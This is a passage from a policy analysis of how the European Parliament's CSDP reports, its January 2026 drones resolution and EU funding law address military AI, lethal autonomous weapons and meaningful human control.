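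The 2025 report omits the 2024 report's reference to the "profound risks" of AI, its warnings about AI-enabled hybrid attacks and its call for governance frameworks. Paragraph 30, on arms control, covers nuclear weapons, other weapons of mass destruction and arms exports, but does not mention autonomous weapons. Length may explain some of these omissions, since the 2025 report has 88 numbered paragraphs and the 2024 report has 197. But in paragraph 26 MEPs still called for an improved regulatory and governance framework for the military use of space, and for anti-satellite weapons in particular, while making no similar request for AI.

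### The passages by type

The table sorts the main passages from the 2023 to 2025 reports into the four kinds. It omits the 2022 report, whose summaries are too general to classify, and recital V of the 2024 report, which makes no demand and does not attribute the risks of AI to an enemy. Numbers refer to operative paragraphs.

| Kind of passage | 2023 (committee text) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
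| Limits | None on autonomous weapons. Export conditions for critical technologies (49) | None on autonomous weapons. Export conditions for critical and emerging technologies (51, 163) | None on autonomous weapons. Limits on foreign takeovers, to keep critical technologies in the EU (10) |
| Acquisition | Drone training for Ukrainian soldiers (8), investment in defence innovation (37), unmanned systems (45), AI for mission communications (52) | AI and drones in joint projects (46), more and faster research funding (55), drone development and procurement (57), investment bank support for AI (83) | AI as a critical capability (recital L, 33), drones and real-time targeting (35), faster research funding (42), a "European DARPA" (44), lessons from Ukraine's autonomous systems (46) |
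| Enemy threat | AI-enabled hybrid attacks and drone swarms (recital Aa), AI-driven disinformation (46) | AI-enabled hybrid attacks and drone swarms (recital AC, 145), misuse of AI by adversaries (56) | Hostile drones (35) |
| Rules | None on military AI | Governance frameworks for military AI (55), a regulation on the use of drones (57) | None on military AI. A governance framework for the military use of space (26) |

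## What explains the differences between the reports, and where else does Parliament set limits on autonomous weapons?

By November 2023, AFET had drafted an annual CSDP report without the call for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. There are four plausible reasons why the call disappeared and stayed away:

- The war in Ukraine and doubts about American protection made MEPs put military strength first.
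- The 2024 European election changed the majority.
- MEPs moved their demands for limits into other texts.
- MEPs had already won part of what they wanted, because EU law withholds European Defence Fund (EDF) money from some autonomous weapons.

The war is the best explanation for the growing interest in military technology. None of the four explanations fully accounts for the missing limits, and MEPs still supported some limits elsewhere. On 22 January 2026, one day after adopting the 2025 report, they passed a separate resolution on drones that called for meaningful human control over lethal force.

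### The war in Ukraine and doubts about US protection

The timing of the differences fits the war in Ukraine well. In the 2022 report, the first after Russia's invasion, MEPs stressed the urgency of developing drones and defences against them for CSDP missions, according to the preamble of the European Parliament's *Drones and new systems of warfare* (2026). The war's strong influence on MEPs' thinking is also clear from the 2026 resolution, in which they noted that drones had caused more casualties in Ukraine than any other weapon, that Russia was making several million a year, and that Russia and China were improving their technology in cycles of three to six months.

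Electronic jamming gives armies a reason to want autonomy. A radio-controlled drone may miss its target if jamming cuts off the pilot, whereas a drone that can recognise the target itself may still hit it. MEPs recalled Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on air bases deep inside Russia, and said its drones could "autonomously identify and engage military targets". They encouraged the EDF to keep supporting AI that lets drones operate and navigate autonomously.

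But a drone can withstand jamming without being autonomous. In the same resolution, MEPs wanted European companies to manufacture fibre-optic cables for drones. A drone that trails such a cable can receive commands without a radio link, so its pilot stays in control, although the cable limits its range. The war therefore explains why MEPs wanted more capable drones, but it did not require them to stop asking for human control.

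Doubts about the United States came later. On 2 April 2025, MEPs adopted both the 2024 CSDP report and *Implementation of the common foreign and security policy* (2025). In the second, they objected to the suspension of American military aid to Ukraine, accused the Trump administration of gambling with trust in the US, and wanted the EU to urgently reduce its military dependence on other countries. By January 2026 they were warning of American "growing unpredictability, short-sighted isolationism and self-centredness", as reported in Agence Europe's *European Parliament denounces unpredictability of US foreign policy* (2026).

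These worries help explain the emphasis on European capability in the two most recent CSDP reports. But they cannot explain why AFET left out the ban in November 2023, more than a year before the change in American policy. Donald Trump was also president in September 2018, when 83 per cent of the MEPs voting supported the resolution on autonomous weapons.

### The 2024 election and the new majority

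The June 2024 election also came too late to explain why the call for a ban was first left out. The Parliament elected in 2019 had called for a ban in February 2022. Seven months before the 2024 election, its foreign affairs committee approved the 2023 text without that call.

The votes on the annual reports give little support to the idea that the election explains why the demand did not return, although it could still be the reason. The groups furthest to the right have not supplied the majority for these reports. On 21 January 2026, MEPs adopted the annual CFSP report by 392 votes to 179, with 83 abstentions. The EPP, the S&D and Renew cast 343 of the votes in favour, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Implementation of the common foreign and security policy*. No member of the Patriots for Europe or of the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations group voted for it, and 60 of the 74 ECR members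 who took part abstained. The vote on the CSDP report that day followed much the same pattern.

The rapporteurs' parties do not explain the differences either. Sven Mikser and Thijs Reuten, who drafted the 2023 and 2025 reports, both belong to the S&D. Reinis Pozņaks, a Latvian member of the right-wing ECR, drafted the drones resolution, which does contain a demand for human control. The move from AFET to SEDE does not explain the difference between Reuten's and Pozņaks's texts, because SEDE was responsible for both.

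The ECR has nevertheless become a more regular partner on defence. In March 2025 it joined the EPP, the S&D, Renew and the Greens in tabling a resolution on the EU's defence white paper. The resolution passed by 419 votes to 204, with 46 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Resolution on the white paper on the future of European defence*. Pozņaks's resolution passed by 483 votes to 68, with 76 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Drones and new systems of warfare*. It won 77 per cent of the vote, a larger share than any annual CSDP report has received since 2016.

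The Left did not support the drones resolution, and many Hungarian MEPs opposed it, according to Unmanned Airspace's *European Parliament recommends major overhaul of the EU's C-UAS capabilities*. This doesn't show that the Left objected to human control, because the resolution has more than 300 paragraphs, most of them about building, buying or shooting down drones, and a group that opposes rearmament had many other reasons to vote against it.

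In the recorded votes on the 2025 CSDP report, MEPs voted separately on 13 existing paragraphs or parts of them. No group forced a recorded vote on the paragraph calling AI a critical capability or the one on lessons from autonomous systems in Ukraine. Paragraph numbering changed slightly between the committee's version and the adopted one, but this does not affect the result.

MEPs also voted on proposals to insert new paragraphs in four places. The voting record lists these only by number, without their wording or sponsors. If any of them would have limited military AI, it failed, because the adopted report contains no such limit. The AI passages do not seem to have caused a major dispute in the plenary, just as the missing ban had not caused one in AFET in 2023.

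### Limits in Parliament's other texts

MEPs might reasonably prefer to deal with weapons law in a foreign policy report or a specialised text, because the annual CSDP reports are mainly about armed forces and missions.

There is some evidence that Parliament continued to call for a ban on LAWS without proper human oversight elsewhere after AFET had left the demand out of the CSDP report. Sabina Kulueva and Agata Bidas, writing for the European Student Think Tank, searched EU documents published after July 2023 for the term "autonomous weapon". They cite one from 2024 in which Parliament urged the EU to work towards a binding legal framework outlawing such weapons.

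The European Parliament's annual CFSP report for 2024 did not mention autonomous weapons or human control over weapons, though it would have been an obvious place to address them. The report covered diplomacy, the United Nations, international humanitarian law and the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. It mentioned drones mainly because Iran was supplying them to Russia.

The official summary of the March 2025 resolution on the white paper does not mention them either, though this is weaker evidence, since such summaries have left out similar demands before. The summary does include the request for a "drones package", which MEPs repeated in the 2024 CSDP report three weeks later and twice more in the drones resolution. This shows they were willing to repeat a demand in several texts when they considered it important.

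#### The drones resolution of January 2026

The drones resolution is the strongest evidence for a division of labour. The table sorts the resolution's main passages on AI, autonomy and the use of force into the same four categories used for the CSDP reports.

| Kind of passage | What MEPs wanted or described | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | A human-in-the-loop principle and meaningful human control over lethal force | 180 |
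| Rules | A binding EU framework for military drone operations, including ethical safeguards; common rules of engagement; human oversight of AI systems that combine data; a framework on civilian harm and accountability | 91, 139, 269, 288 |
| Acquisition | Anti-personnel drone units; on-board AI and autonomous swarms; EDF money for AI autonomy; training in autonomous targeting | 62, 81, 120, 177, 248 |
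| Enemy threat | Fully autonomous swarms, deep strikes and targeted assassinations | 179 |

In paragraph 180, MEPs called on member states to ensure that international law and "a human-in-the-loop principle" strictly govern new weapons, including drones with autonomous capabilities. A human in the loop usually means that a weapon cannot attack until a person approves. This is stricter than the EPP's 2018 motion, which required only that an operator be able to watch the weapon and call it off. If European governments followed paragraph 180, their forces could not use LAWS.

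The paragraph is still narrower than the position in the 2021 CSDP report. It addresses only member states and does not call for an international treaty, so it offers no protection against Russian or Chinese autonomous weapons. Parliament cited UN recommendations on LAWS in the preamble, but not its own resolution of September 2018.

It is also hard to reconcile with some other paragraphs. MEPs wanted soldiers to train in "autonomous targeting" and companies to develop autonomous swarms, and they described the autonomous drones of Operation Spiderweb without criticism. An army could meet both sets of demands by letting a drone find a target by itself but not fire without approval. But jamming could then defeat the drone at the last moment, which is the problem autonomy is supposed to solve. MEPs did not say which requirement should take priority.

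Human control is easy to overlook in a text this long. The European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on drones* begins with an overview of Parliament's requests that mentions infrastructure, small companies, Ukraine, raw materials, export rules and training, but not human control.

SEDE has also prepared a report on joint defence projects. According to *MEPs set out guidance for flagship European defence projects of common interest*, its rapporteur, Lucia Annunziata of the S&D, described a shift in warfare towards drones and "AI-enabled weapons" and argued for the shared command, communications and intelligence systems that support them. Her comment is about capability, but a short quotation in a press release is poor evidence of what the report contains.

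Overall, the division of labour between the texts is only partial. Some limits survived in other texts, but the binding treaty is missing from the 2024 CFSP report and the drones resolution, both suitable places for it. The division also means that a government that reads only the annual CSDP report will not learn that Parliament wants a person to approve lethal attacks.

### What EU funding law already rules out

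Parliament has had more success restricting funding than securing the treaty. Under Regulation (EU) 2021/697, the EDF cannot support the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" in strikes against humans. This exclusion is binding, unlike anything in the CSDP reports. The fund may still pay for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes".

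Its scope is limited, however:

- It covers strikes against humans. A drone that attacks only unoccupied radars falls outside it, while one that attacks tanks raises the question of whether destroying a tank with its crew inside is a strike against humans.
- It covers weapons without the *possibility* of meaningful control. A drone with both a supervised and a fully autonomous mode might qualify for funding, even if soldiers later used only the autonomous mode.
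- It covers money from the fund. A government can develop or buy the same weapon with its own budget.

The exception for countermeasures lets companies use EDF money to work on defences against drone swarms. The September 2018 resolution contained a similar exception. As Kulueva and Bidas note, Parliament did not count weapons as LAWS if they were designed to defend a country's own forces and population against missiles, munitions and aircraft.

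This partial success does not explain why the call for a ban disappeared. Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation in April 2021, ten months before MEPs called for a treaty in the 2021 CSDP report. MEPs welcomed the regulation in the same report, so they evidently did not think the funding rule had settled the matter.

#### Do newer programmes repeat the exclusion?

Each EU defence programme has its own regulation, so the EDF exclusion does not automatically apply to the others. Kulueva and Bidas found similar funding bans in two EU laws from 2023. They also cite a 2024 Commission document, probably the proposal for the European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP), that would rule out buying such weapons. The proposal is good evidence that the Commission wanted to extend the exclusion from research to procurement, but Parliament and the Council adopted EDIP in 2025, and the final law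 may differ.

The next test is the Programme for Agile and Rapid Defence Innovation (AGILE), which the Commission proposed on 25 March 2026 to get new technologies, including AI and robotics, to armed forces quickly. SEDE and Parliament's industry committee adopted their position on 25 June, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs back new EU defence innovation programme* (2026). The top of the press release highlights fast innovation, simpler rules for small companies and Ukraine's right to buy the products. The exclusion matters more than these highlights suggest, because a programme that funds fast work on AI and robotics could easily receive applications for autonomous weapons.

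The EDF exclusion may not last. According to the preamble of the drones resolution, the Commission has proposed a European Competitiveness Fund that would repeal Regulation (EU) 2021/697. The exclusion would then end unless the new law included a similar one. MEPs can influence this because Parliament legislates on the fund jointly with the Council.

In paragraph 134 of the drones resolution, however, the European Parliament wanted funding for drones to depend "exclusively" on efficiency, security, resilience and operational performance. Read literally, this rules out a condition on human control. But the paragraph appears under a heading that mentions environmental and social criteria, so MEPs may only have wanted to keep those criteria out of funding decisions. They did not propose to remove the EDF exclusion.

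### The case for binding limits and the case for capability

Supporters of binding limits doubt that armed forces will keep people in control voluntarily. Kulueva and Bidas argue that machines struggle to tell civilians from combatants, or to judge whether the military value of an attack justifies the harm to civilians. If a machine kills unlawfully, it may also be unclear who is responsible. They cite the AI systems Israel used to identify suspected Hamas members in Gaza. People approved the targets but, in Kulueva and Bidas's view, did not exercise effective oversight. A rule requiring only that someone approve each attack would not solve this problem.

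They therefore want the EU to require human supervision throughout an operation, a switch that can disable the weapon, and records of how it chose its targets. Yet they also suggest allowing LAWS in areas without civilians, which would be regulation rather than a ban. They sometimes call Parliament's 2018 resolution "legislation", which makes the EU's existing position look firmer than it is, because the resolution is not binding.

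Those who put capability first argue from the danger of losing a war. Pozņaks argued that "Europe can no longer rely on structures designed for a bygone era", according to the ECR Group's *SEDE backs ECR-led report on drones and modern warfare*. Rivals update their drones every few months, so a European drone that spends years in testing could be obsolete by the time soldiers receive it. In the drones resolution, MEPs therefore encouraged governments to allow urgent use of systems that were not yet fully certified, with evaluation in controlled environments.

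Supporters of limits can reply that testing shows an army whether its software mistakes an ambulance for a military truck. They can also point to the MEPs' own warning about autonomous swarms and assassinations, since an international ban would also aim to protect Europeans from these. The EDF exclusion shows that a limit can leave most military AI unrestricted, including navigation, logistics and defence against missiles.

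The best reply from those who put military capability first is that Russia might refuse to join a treaty, or join and cheat. A supervised drone may differ from an autonomous one by only a few lines of software, which inspectors could not see from outside. This is a strong argument against relying on a treaty for protection. It is a weaker argument against human control in Europe's own forces, unless they would lose battles because human control causes delay or requires a communications link. Evidence from Ukraine could help settle that question.

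A treaty would also need the agreement of governments outside Europe. The UN talks on autonomous weapons have run for more than a decade without producing a treaty. They work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement there. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

If SEDE follows the same timetable as last year, the plenary will vote on the next annual CSDP report in January 2027. Even if the committee's draft does not call for a binding treaty, MEPs could add the demand by amendment.
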